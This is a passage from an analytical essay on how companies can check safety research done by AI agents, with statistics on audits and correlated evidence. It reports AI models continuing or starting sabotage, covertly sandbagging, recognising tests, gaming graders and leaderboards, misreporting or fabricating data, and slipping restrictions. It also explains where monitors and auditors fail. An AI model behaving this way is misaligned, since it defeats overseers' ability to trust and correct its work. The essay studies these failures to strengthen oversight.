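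A refusal can also be mistaken for finished work. When the models worked alone, they could signal that a task was complete, and both of the models that often refused sometimes gave this signal without attempting the task. A company that recorded only the signal would think the research had been done. If the model explains that it is refusing, the error is in the company's records, but if it gives no explanation, its behavior starts to look like sandbagging.

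UK AISI ran the next round in April 2026. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers 297 scenarios and four models: Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The models had to complete every task without human help. None sabotaged the research unprompted, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

The institute also tested whether models would continue or correct sabotage that had already begun. It had another model produce a record of an agent sabotaging a project, cut the record off partway through, and gave it to the model under test as its own history. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

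When Mythos Preview did continue sabotage and the record included reasoning about it, that reasoning disagreed with the work the model presented to users 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know why Mythos Preview was so different.

Continuing sabotage is weaker evidence of a bad motive than starting it, because a model may imitate whatever is in its history without having any goal of its own. The cheating in Vaid's experiments also persisted mainly within a single conversation. The test still matters in practice because companies often have one model pick up work that another has begun, and a model that continues sabotage 7% of the time is a poor safeguard against a model that started it.

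By July the institute had made its scenarios more realistic and run the tests again. Anthropic published the results for five models alongside Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Continued sabotage, April 2026 | Continued sabotage, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | not reported |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0.8% |
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 1.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | not reported | 0.8% |
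| Mythos 5 | not reported | 13.6% |
| Opus 5 | not reported | 0.1% |

Opus 5 did not sabotage research unprompted in July either, and it continued sabotage in only two of 1,482 runs. Mythos 5 continued sabotage far more often than any other model in either round. Safety therefore did not improve steadily from one model to the next.

The rate for Mythos Preview fell by three quarters between April and July, while the rate for Opus 4.7 rose from zero. The institute tested pre-release versions of both models in April and the released versions in July, so the models had changed somewhat, as had the scenarios. But the size of the shift suggests that neither 7% nor 0.1% is a fixed property of a model. Comparisons between models tested at the same time and in the same way are more reliable.

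### What developers have seen

Companies can also look for sabotage in real use. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, the model tried to get around a restriction, apparently to complete the user's request. In similarly rare cases, it misled people about how it had reached an answer.

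Anthropic also searched for sandbagging in 850 records from tests of dangerous abilities, 150 of which involved AI research. An AI grader rated 18 records as at least slightly suspicious or strange. In 16 of these, the model had noticed a way to score more points but declined to use it because that would have been cheating. A search that looked only for unexpectedly low scores would mistake these cases for sandbagging.

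One of the other two records resembles the missing experiment. The model considered pointing out some limitations but decided they were outside the scope of the question and left them out. Anthropic generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected its results, though it describes the audit as lightweight.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) is less reassuring about detection. Astra could underperform without its monitors noticing when OpenAI instructed it to, and it could sometimes carry out certain sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they reflect Astra's ability to do these things rather than its inclination to. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as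 GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to a summary of the card by MindStudio, a company that makes tools for building AI agents, OpenAI also acknowledges that evaluators therefore probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly of its own accord. This makes the lower number of flags harder to interpret. Astra may misbehave less, or OpenAI's monitors may miss more of what it does, particularly since OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning.

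*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) finds no indication that current models sabotage research on their own, but it cites OpenAI as reporting signs that some of them covertly underperform. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in general as "very low" in July, but raised this to "low" for Fable 5.1 in September, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

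### How much a clean record rules out

If a test finds no sabotage in n tasks, and the people or AI systems checking those tasks would notice a fraction d of any cases, then at 95% confidence the true rate of sabotage is below roughly

3 / (n × d)

If the 297 scenarios of April 2026 were a random sample of an agent's real work and the checkers never missed anything, finding no sabotage would rule out a rate above about 1%. If the checkers noticed only one case in five (an invented figure), the limit would rise to 5%. For sandbagging by Astra, d may be close to zero, and then even a very long record without a detected case would rule out almost nothing.

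The scenarios are also not a random sample. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very confident of not being caught, or wait for a trigger that the tests did not include. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not help detect such a model. The results are therefore much better evidence against frequent, careless sabotage than against rare, selective sabotage.

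A model may also recognise the test and behave well because of it. In the first study, the best model could tell the institute's simulation of ordinary coding work from real use 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise because the stakes were much higher than in everyday work. Anthropic reports that by July, Opus 5 could tell simulated from real records 95% of the time when asked to compare them, partly because the institute had found better ways to ask. When not asked, Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 9.8% of scenarios, but models may be able to act on a suspicion without writing it down.

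A test can still be useful when the model recognises it as a test. Souly and colleagues argue that if a model is suspicious only because the task is important, it should be just as suspicious when a company gives it an equally important real task. The test would then still predict how the model behaves on real tasks. But this argument holds only if companies give agents real tasks that resemble the test scenarios, and it doesn't apply when an artificial detail reveals the test.

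In one alignment test, OpenAI planted an illicit shortcut in a set of very hard security problems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the shortcut most of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the setup was contrived and that Astra recognised it as a test at least some of the time, so its restraint may not carry over to real work.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make it behave worse in real settings. Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute noted that Astra often considers whether its surroundings are simulated. The institute added that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before taking prohibited actions. A research agent that mistook a real safety project for an exercise might see little harm in doing it badly.

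Some of the evidence about Claude models also comes from other Claude models. Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million episodes from Opus 5's training. Mythos 5, which continued sabotage in 13.6% of the institute's runs, judged Opus 5's behaviour in thousands of simulated conversations. Mythos 5 then reviewed a near-final draft of Anthropic's alignment assessment, with access to many of the company's internal discussions.

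The review seems to have been useful. Mythos 5 pointed out that the draft did not cover how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and understated how often Opus 5 retracted confident claims. Anthropic found these criticisms broadly reasonable and revised the draft. Its staff could check both points against their own records, but they would have had to repeat much of the review to find out whether Mythos 5 had left out a more serious problem.

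## Which checks can catch wrong research

A company that receives a safety report from an agent can examine the report itself or how the agent produced it. Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader could work through the equations (output) or find out who wrote it and how careful they were (process), and most people do some of each.

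With human researchers, managers do the process check almost without noticing. A manager who has worked with someone for years has good evidence that this person is trying to do honest research. Companies have less such evidence about an agent, so they need to examine its output more closely.

Checking the process means predicting how an agent will behave on work that nobody can check. Researchers can study its behavior on tasks with known answers, or examine the model's internals, and then judge whether its good conduct would carry over. A scheming agent could behave well in those tests, in which case researchers would need output checks to catch what the tests missed.

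No single check covers every way research can go wrong:

| What went wrong | Check most likely to catch it | How it can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| The method works only on the tests it was built for | Held-out test | The held-out test has the same flaw |
| The score was lucky | Replication | Nobody has time to repeat the study |
| The agent changed its explanation to fit the results | Method written down beforehand | The method was bad from the start |
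| The code does something the paper does not mention | Comparing code with the written account | Both describe the same wrong experiment |
| The agent left out failed runs | Reading the logs | The logs are incomplete or too long to read |
| A decisive experiment is missing | Expert review or debate | Nobody thinks of the experiment |

### Testing the result again

Anthropic's August experiment combined most of these checks. For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. They stored the data under a separate user account, and the operating system let only the scoring program read it, so keeping it hidden did not depend on the agents obeying a rule.

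A held-out test exposes a method that has learned quirks of the practice questions, unless the hidden questions share those quirks. This is how some tricks still worked on the held-out problems in Anthropic's April experiment. The test also becomes less reliable once researchers use it to choose between methods, because the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one. Chen and colleagues used it this way to pick methods for further testing. They therefore treated Petri, the open-ended audit, as the real test, because they hadn't used its scores to select anything.

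The audit also covered lower-ranked methods for deception and prompt injection. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, where lower is better. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Using the winning method instead of a mid-ranked one therefore made little or no difference to how the models behaved in the audit. One method near the bottom of the deception leaderboard had slightly improved results on every benchmark, but its audit score was 8.1, worse than with no training.

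Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure and did not settle on an explanation. The leading methods may have scored higher because of luck or peculiarities of the benchmarks, or the audit may be too coarse to detect small improvements. In any case, a company with only the leaderboard would have overestimated what the last day of searching achieved.

Replication, or repeating a study, is the most direct way to catch a result that was due to luck. Chen and colleagues retrained their chosen methods on larger models, where a score that came from one lucky run would be unlikely to recur. They could not retrain every method because the agents produced far more than people could rerun.

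AI agents could repeat the research, but they can fail in ways that look like success. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an earlier test in which agents that lacked the materials to reproduce a result sometimes just returned the number from the paper. In another earlier test, an agent's conclusions varied when researchers repeated the same audit. In the paper's own experiments, a checklist filled in by a study's authors could influence which code the auditing agent inspected. If the author is also an agent, it could unintentionally steer the audit of its own work.

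Replicating an experiment also repeats any mistake in its design. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example from neuroscience. He found two very different figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments will produce the same two figures. Wentworth thinks one of the experiments doesn't measure what it is assumed to measure, probably because a chemical can clear the gap between two cells well before the cells have reabsorbed it.

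Carlsmith answers that once somebody has suggested this explanation, scientists can design an experiment to test it. That seems right, but somebody has to think of the explanation first, and repeating the original experiments would not produce it.

### Comparing the account with the work

A researcher who has already seen the results can find a reason why the method was bound to work. To prevent this, each agent in the August experiment had to write a short paper before training anything. The paper gave the motivation, the earlier work it drew on, the training objective, the data source and the settings. The system then locked the text and attached it to whatever score the method received.

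Writing the method down first makes it much harder to invent a justification afterwards. It doesn't catch a bad idea that is described honestly, and it didn't stop agents from rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score.

Chen and colleagues also used the locked paper to check the code. One AI monitor checked the code for rule violations, such as training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed in any way that mattered, or if the paper left out a detail needed to repeat the work. Approval applied only to that exact version of the code, so the agent had to apply again if it changed a line. The scoring program rejected unapproved code.

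These monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents they were checking. If the model doesn't recognize that a shortcut is a problem when writing code, it may also miss the problem when reviewing that code.

Agents' papers disagree with their code often enough that researchers have started to classify the mismatches. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) separates papers whose results disagree with the logs from papers that claim components or settings missing from the code. It counts invented references separately. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents a tool that looks for these mismatches by reading the code and then running it.

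In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) exposed one kind of mismatch between what an automated research system reports and what it did. They gave two such systems a classification task and deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples. With 20% of the labels wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 80%, but one of the systems, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% in two such runs. Its code showed that it had often replaced the data with a smaller sample or with examples it had made up, and its papers sometimes failed to mention this.

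A careful reader who knew the ceiling would have been suspicious of 100%. The other system, Agent Laboratory, reported a plausible-looking 66% in a run where the ceiling was 70%. It had also used invented data without saying so, and a reader could have discovered this only from the code and logs.

A paper can also match its code and still describe an experiment that is too small to support a conclusion. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* reports that 82.1% of the papers by one agent, Kimi Code, were underpowered in this way. Comparing the text with the code would not reveal the problem, because the code runs the experiment that the paper describes.

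### Reading the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the code and logs help an AI auditor. They looked at four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, using misleading measures, and reporting only the best runs. For each flaw they collected 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Some flaws rarely or never occurred naturally, so the researchers planted them. An auditor running on Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, code and logs.

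Given only the paper, the auditor flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44% of the sound ones, for an overall accuracy of 51%, barely better than chance. With the code and logs, it flagged 78% of the flawed projects and 30% of the sound ones, and its accuracy rose to 74%. Accuracy improved most for leaked test data, from 46% to 80%. The share of selective reporting cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

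The auditor had an easier job than a real one in one respect, because its instructions told it which flaw to look for and how to recognise it. But it was a fairly weak model by current standards. The comparison between the two conditions is more informative than the absolute numbers, and it strongly supports giving auditors everything.

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, report much better results with a research system that they designed for auditing from the start. It saves every action at a checkpoint, along with the code and data as they stood at the time, and separate audit agents can question this record or rerun parts of it. When Queen and colleagues planted errors in the system's claims, an AI auditor with the full record achieved an F1 score of 96.5%. (F1 combines the share of errors the auditor finds with the share of its accusations that are correct.)

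The study also asked people to look for planted errors. The proportion of reported findings that matched a planted error was nine times as high among people who could use an audit agent as among those who had only the paper and the code. The people with the agent also had access to the full record, so the comparison can't show how much each advantage contributed. The ratio may also be due as much to poor performance without help as to good performance with it.

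The most persuasive evidence from *DiscoveryAgent* is that audit agents caught a mistake nobody had planted. The research system had gained access to its test data while building a model. The checkpoints let Queen and colleagues find the round where this happened, return to an earlier state, block the access and repeat the affected work. With only a final paper to check, they would have either missed the mistake or had to discard all the work.

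In the August experiment, the logs were too long for a model to read at once, so the monitor split each log into chunks. It rated every chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a completed cheat) and summarised the chunks in layers until a single summary remained. Any chunk rated 4 or more triggered a full review. The monitor worked only after each run had ended, so it could keep a cheat out of the published results but not stop one in progress. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on its score might tamper with the scoring or cherry-pick its runs.

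Logs are most informative when they include the agent's reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what frontier models are doing.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

Even complete logs help only if someone can understand them, a problem that Arcadia Impact's three case studies examine. In each, four to six Claude agents worked for around 16 hours and submitted about 200 findings, which were scored by a hidden test for a shared leaderboard.

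The researchers found that their most useful tool was a "check-in", in which they copied an agent's conversation partway through the run and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. Another model then rated, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's aim and behaviour matched what the researchers intended.

In one project, agents worked on teaching a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work, but the check-ins contradicted this. One agent had killed its own run to copy a competitor. Another had stopped using the practice test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and sent in more than ten near-identical submissions in a row. This behaviour was easy to miss partly because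 it didn't spoil the overall result.

In another project, the agents had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, so the leaderboard could no longer show improvement. They then devised harder tests of their own and found a method that worked. Arcadia considers this by far the most successful of the three projects. It was also hard to verify, because the agents increasingly described their work in a private shorthand that people struggled to follow.

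The last project was the most open-ended. The agents were to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers are absorbing their opinions from Claude, and an AI judge graded the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text, hoping to get a high grade by luck. When the researchers asked for proper research, the agents kept pursuing the score, following their original instructions.

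Arcadia then repeated the project with a different model, and the researcher dismissed the whole run as more of the same. But this time the check-ins showed some real work, because one agent had begun collecting data from an online forum for alignment research after a restart. It went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place.

The researchers overlooked cheating in a run that seemed to go well and good research in one that seemed to go badly. Arcadia suspects that people who already have an impression of a run will ask an AI to search the logs for whatever they expect to find. If so, a company will learn less from reviewing logs as it comes to trust its agents more.

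Arcadia acknowledges that an agent may lie in a check-in. The work an agent has submitted over several hours is better evidence than its answers to questions. The problem of private shorthand may be easier to fix. A company could score a method only after a different agent had rebuilt it from written instructions, so a method whose explanation nobody could follow would receive no credit.

### How well reviewers find errors

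Expert review is the traditional check on research, and AI systems now do a good deal of it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI reviewers on 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They planted 357 errors of four types: mathematical slips, inconsistent numbers, misreported citations and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the paper. Each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. They spread the errors over three copies of each paper and kept a clean copy to measure false alarms.

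In astrophysics, Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found the most errors, 71%. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most, 81%. The three strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors. A year earlier, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and Payan, 2025) tested models on planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims. The best model, GPT-5, identified 39% of them when allowed ten guesses. The two tests differ too much to give a rate of progress, but AI reviewers have probably improved a lot.

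AI reviewers also vary widely in how many errors they find. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two smaller systems trained specifically on past reviews found less than 3% in either field. A company that relies on AI review without measuring how many errors its reviewer catches could be missing almost all of them.

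Instructions mattered nearly as much as the model. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, found 29% of the astrophysics errors when it got the one-sentence request and 61% with detailed instructions. It had the same tools both times, but it wrote scripts to check the papers' calculations, 21 in all, only when it had the detailed instructions. Even then, it never opened any of the cited papers. Skepthical, which has to open them, found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for the next best system. A control protocol should therefore require reviewers to carry out the important checks, because they may skip optional ones.

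For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about clean papers were clearly wrong. Complaints about mathematics were wrong much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

These are errors a reviewer can point to on the page, and most of them would count as honest mistakes. Deliberate errors are harder to catch. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* found in November 2026 that auditors often miss sabotage in safety research. Zubeldia and colleagues also left out missing controls and inadequate experiments, because there is no agreed answer to score a reviewer against. This is a large omission for alignment research, where Carlsmith notes that people still disagree about which of the existing human work is any good. An expert's approval of an agent's conceptual argument may therefore depend mostly on which expert the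 company asked.

### Confirming that nothing is missing

Wentworth raises a difficulty that would remain even with excellent reviewers. When people ask an AI whether a paper lacks any key idea and it names one, they can usually check whether it is right, but they have no way to confirm a reply that the paper looks good. He says he already runs into this when he presents a model of some problem and the AI praises it without mentioning a basic confusion.

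Carlsmith replies that, as long as the AI isn't deliberately withholding ideas, other fields have the same problem. A company that asks an AI for a more efficient model design can test the designs it suggests, but can't prove that the AI has suggested the best one. Alignment researchers could borrow whatever techniques companies develop for getting good suggestions from AIs. Wentworth roughly accepts the comparison.

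Carlsmith's reply is a good answer to the claim that alignment research is uniquely hard to automate. It is less reassuring about safety assessments, where a company could release a model because the assessment left out the one test on which the model would have lied. Carlsmith also sets aside agents that withhold ideas on purpose, which a control protocol has to allow for.

Debate between AIs is a partial workaround for the problem. One AI defends a study, another attacks it, and a person judges. A human reviewer might not notice what the 40 honesty experiments in the earlier example left out, but an opponent whose job is to find the biggest gap might. The judge would only have to decide whether the gap matters, and could then order the experiment that would fill it.

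A debate still can't show that nothing is missing, only that the opponent named nothing convincing. Debaters that are copies of the same model probably have the same gaps in their knowledge, and if they are scheming, both may prefer to keep quiet about what is missing. The judge's ability also limits what debate can catch. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could assess a new result in string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AIs argue about it. He thinks research at the level of the best human experts should be considerably easier to judge than superhuman research, but regards it as an open question how far such methods go.

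Dividing up the work has its own problems. Carlsmith mentions a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which splitting programming tasks into small pieces was less efficient than giving each whole task to one person. He also expects that reviewers would often struggle to judge a paper from its individual paragraphs. A missing experiment is especially hard to spot this way because it doesn't appear in any paragraph.

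*Tampered ML* (2026) tests a narrower skill that might help. A model has to choose the sounder of two short plans for the same experiment, one of which contains a planted flaw. A company could use this skill by having several agents plan the same study independently and comparing their plans. If four of five plans included an experiment, its absence from the fifth would stand out, but the comparison would not reveal an experiment that every agent overlooked.

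### How many studies to audit

No company can check everything its agents produce with this much care, so it might audit a random sample. If a share f of the studies is corrupt, and an audit detects a corrupt study with probability d, then n audits find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

Suppose 5% of studies are corrupt and an audit catches 40% of the corrupt studies it examines. Each audit then has a 2% chance of finding a corrupt study, and 50 audits have a 64% chance of finding at least one. It would take 149 audits to raise that chance to 95%.

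If only one study in 1,000 is corrupt, the same 50 audits find a corrupt study 2% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 7,500 audits. Random audits are therefore a reasonable defence against an agent that often does bad work, but close to useless against one that rarely does. Even if auditors caught every corrupt study they looked at, 50 audits would find one only 5% of the time.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. The AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested with code and logs flagged 78% of flawed projects and 30% of sound ones. If 5% of a company's projects were flawed, this auditor would on average flag two flawed projects and 14 sound ones in a sample of 50. Someone would have to investigate all 16 to find the two, and might become less careful after a dozen false alarms.

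Auditing a random sample of studies can warn a company that something is wrong with its agents, but it does little to protect any particular decision. If the release of a model depends on 20 studies, the company should audit all 20. At the 40% detection rate assumed above, each corrupt study would still have a 60% chance of passing one audit. Three independent audits would reduce that chance to 22%. Three audits by copies of the same model could leave it close to 60%, because the copies are likely to overlook the same problems.

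## How far a favourable result from an agent should be believed

Suppose an agent tests a new model for deception and reports that it found none, and auditors find nothing wrong with the study. How much the report should change the company's view of the model still depends on how often the company would have received the same report about a deceptive model.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one possibility over another. For a favourable result, meaning that the study finds no problem, it is

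likelihood ratio = chance of a favourable result if the model is safe / chance of a favourable result if it is unsafe

If safe and unsafe models pass equally often, the ratio of their pass rates is 1 and a pass gives no evidence about whether a model is safe. In safety engineering, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the logarithm of the same kind of ratio to judge how well evidence separates a true safety claim from a false one.

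Suppose an honest study finds no problem in 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. That result is then 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the company thought before the study that the model had a 20% chance of being unsafe, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of safety. Multiplying by 9.5 makes them 38 to 1, which leaves a 2.6% chance that the model is unsafe.

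Now suppose the agent hides a bad result with probability s, and the company's checks catch this with probability d. An unsafe model can pass because the study honestly misses the problem, which happens 10% of the time. It can also pass because the study finds the problem, the agent hides it and the checks fail:

chance that an unsafe model passes = 0.10 + 0.90 × s × (1 − d)

With the same invented figures, the results are:

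| Agent and checks | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a model that passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never hides a bad result | 10% | 9.5 | 2.6% |
| Agent hides 20%, checks catch half | 19% | 5.0 | 4.8% |
| Agent hides all, checks catch half | 55% | 1.7 | 12.6% |

(An agent that hides bad results would also hide false alarms about safe models, but these are rare enough that including them hardly changes the ratios.)

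When the agent hides every bad result, only the checks provide evidence. Without them, every model would pass and the company would learn nothing.

### Unfavourable results

An unfavourable result, unlike a favourable one, remains just as credible when some bad results are hidden. An honest study finds a problem in 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones, so an unfavourable result is 18 times as likely if the model is unsafe, and it raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 20% to 82%. If half of all bad results stay hidden, the company hears of a problem in 45% of unsafe models and 2.5% of safe ones. The ratio is still 18, so the company gets fewer warnings, but each one still raises the chance to 82%.

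This assumes that the agent has no reason to invent problems, but it might have one if it objected to the project or wanted to waste the company's time. If it invented a problem in 20% of the cases where it would otherwise have found none, and nobody reran the tests, the ratio for an unfavourable result would fall from 18 to 3.8.

### Ten favourable results

A safety assessment rests on many studies, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that combining their results can go badly wrong even if every study is correct within its stated uncertainty. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the "persona selection model", roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong at once.

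Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each study has a 0.9 chance of a favourable result if the model is safe and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. One favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the ten studies are independent, the company can multiply their ratios to get 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. Ten favourable results would then reduce a 20% chance that the model is unsafe to about 1 in 236,000.

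Now add a 5% chance that a shared false assumption makes all ten studies favourable whatever the model is like. The chance of ten favourable results is then

if the model is safe: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.381

if the model is unsafe: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.050006

and the likelihood ratio is 0.381 / 0.050006, or about 7.6. The chance that the model is unsafe is now 3.2%, more than 7,000 times what the company would have calculated by treating the studies as independent. Almost all of the 0.050006 comes from the shared assumption. The studies themselves would hardly ever clear an unsafe model ten times in a row by chance.

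People probably will believe agents' work less because they know it is unreliable, and much of the harm would then be wasted research rather than false confidence. But discounting each study separately is the wrong correction. If the company cautiously treated each ratio as 2 instead of 3, ten studies would still give it a combined ratio of 1,024.

Under these assumptions, running more studies eventually makes things worse:

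| Favourable studies, with none unfavourable | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 5% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 27 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.3 |

The ratio peaks at five studies because each sound study has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe model. Ten sound studies of a safe model would all be favourable only 35% of the time, so a long run of only favourable results starts to suggest that the tests are broken. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups. If one line-up in 100 is biased against the suspect, and the suspect is equally likely beforehand to be guilty or innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can make the police 95% certain of guilt. The paper also cites a rule of ancient Jewish law under which a court that unanimously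 condemned a defendant to death had to acquit him.

Nine favourable results and one unfavourable one can therefore be better evidence of safety than ten favourable ones. In the example, the unfavourable result proves that the shared flaw is absent, and the ratio rises to about 2,800. It rises that far partly because the example assumes that the flaw never lets an unfavourable result through. If the flaw let one through 1% of the time, the ratio would be 79, still about ten times the ratio for ten favourable results. I would not want a company to be reassured by failed tests for this reason, but it can get the same benefit by running the tests on a model that it has deliberately trained to deceive.

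 If the tests catch that model, a flaw that hides every lie becomes much less likely.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the reported figure. An assessment that put the chance of a model being unsafe at 1 in 236,000 would therefore mostly be a claim about how reliable its own reasoning is.

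### How independent AI systems are

Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors to three sources. Agents may have the same weights, training data or reward model. Human reviewers may share biases. And different studies may rely on the same methods and concepts, whoever carries them out.

Researchers have measured the overlap most directly for AI judges. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

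n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

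Using better models doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on one set of comparisons. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

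Using models from different companies may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none among leading models. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones increased independence more, making the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9. But the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so the added independence did not make up for the weaker models' errors.

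People may provide more independent checks than AIs. Kohli estimates that human panels are roughly twice as independent as AI panels. This probably overstates the humans' independence, because the study took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made would not count as one. These studies all concern short answers, and errors in whole research projects may overlap more or less.

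Independent work could strengthen the evidence considerably. Suppose the company in the earlier example has agents do five of the ten studies and gives the other five to people who use different methods. Each group of studies has a separate 5% chance of a flaw that affects all five. Ten favourable results then have a ratio of 11.7 × 11.7, or about 136, compared with 7.6 when one flaw could affect all ten. But if there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that affects both groups, such as a mistaken idea of what deception looks like, the ratio drops to 30. If people copied the agents' design instead, their replications would add much less.

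### Building a safety assessment from related studies

One remedy is to map which pieces of evidence depend on which. Safety engineers do this with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams in which arrows connect each uncertain fact to whatever depends on it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example from software testing, a mistake in a program's specification can affect both the program and the standard that testers use to judge its output, so a faulty program may pass. With made-up probabilities, a faulty program passed 33% of the time. This fell to 13% when they required evidence that the specification was testable before testing began. Similarly, an alignment research agent's mistaken idea of honesty could shape both the training meant to make a model honest and the test of whether the training worked.

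A map can include only the connections that somebody has noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that software cannot derive one automatically from a safety argument, because the argument doesn't record the dependencies. Bowkis and colleagues add that studies can be related as a group even when no two of them are related, and that the connections can change suddenly. For instance, many studies might assume that a model cannot manipulate its own training. If the next model learns how, all of those studies fail at once. Banks made a similar mistake before 2008, when they estimated how often mortgages would default together from years in which house prices had mostly risen.

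If the company can't tell how far two lines of evidence overlap, it can calculate the remaining doubt for different amounts of overlap. Suppose one line of evidence leaves a 5% doubt about a claim and another leaves 10%. If the doubts are independent, the two lines together leave 0.5%. If the weaker line adds nothing to the stronger one, the doubt stays at 5%. A company that would release the model at 0.5% but not at 5% therefore has to investigate the overlap.

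Overlap matters less when an argument needs all its parts to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of an argument that a model would not help cyberattackers. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. They got the same figure whether they assumed the parts were independent or simply added up the doubts about each one. They suspect that such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future.

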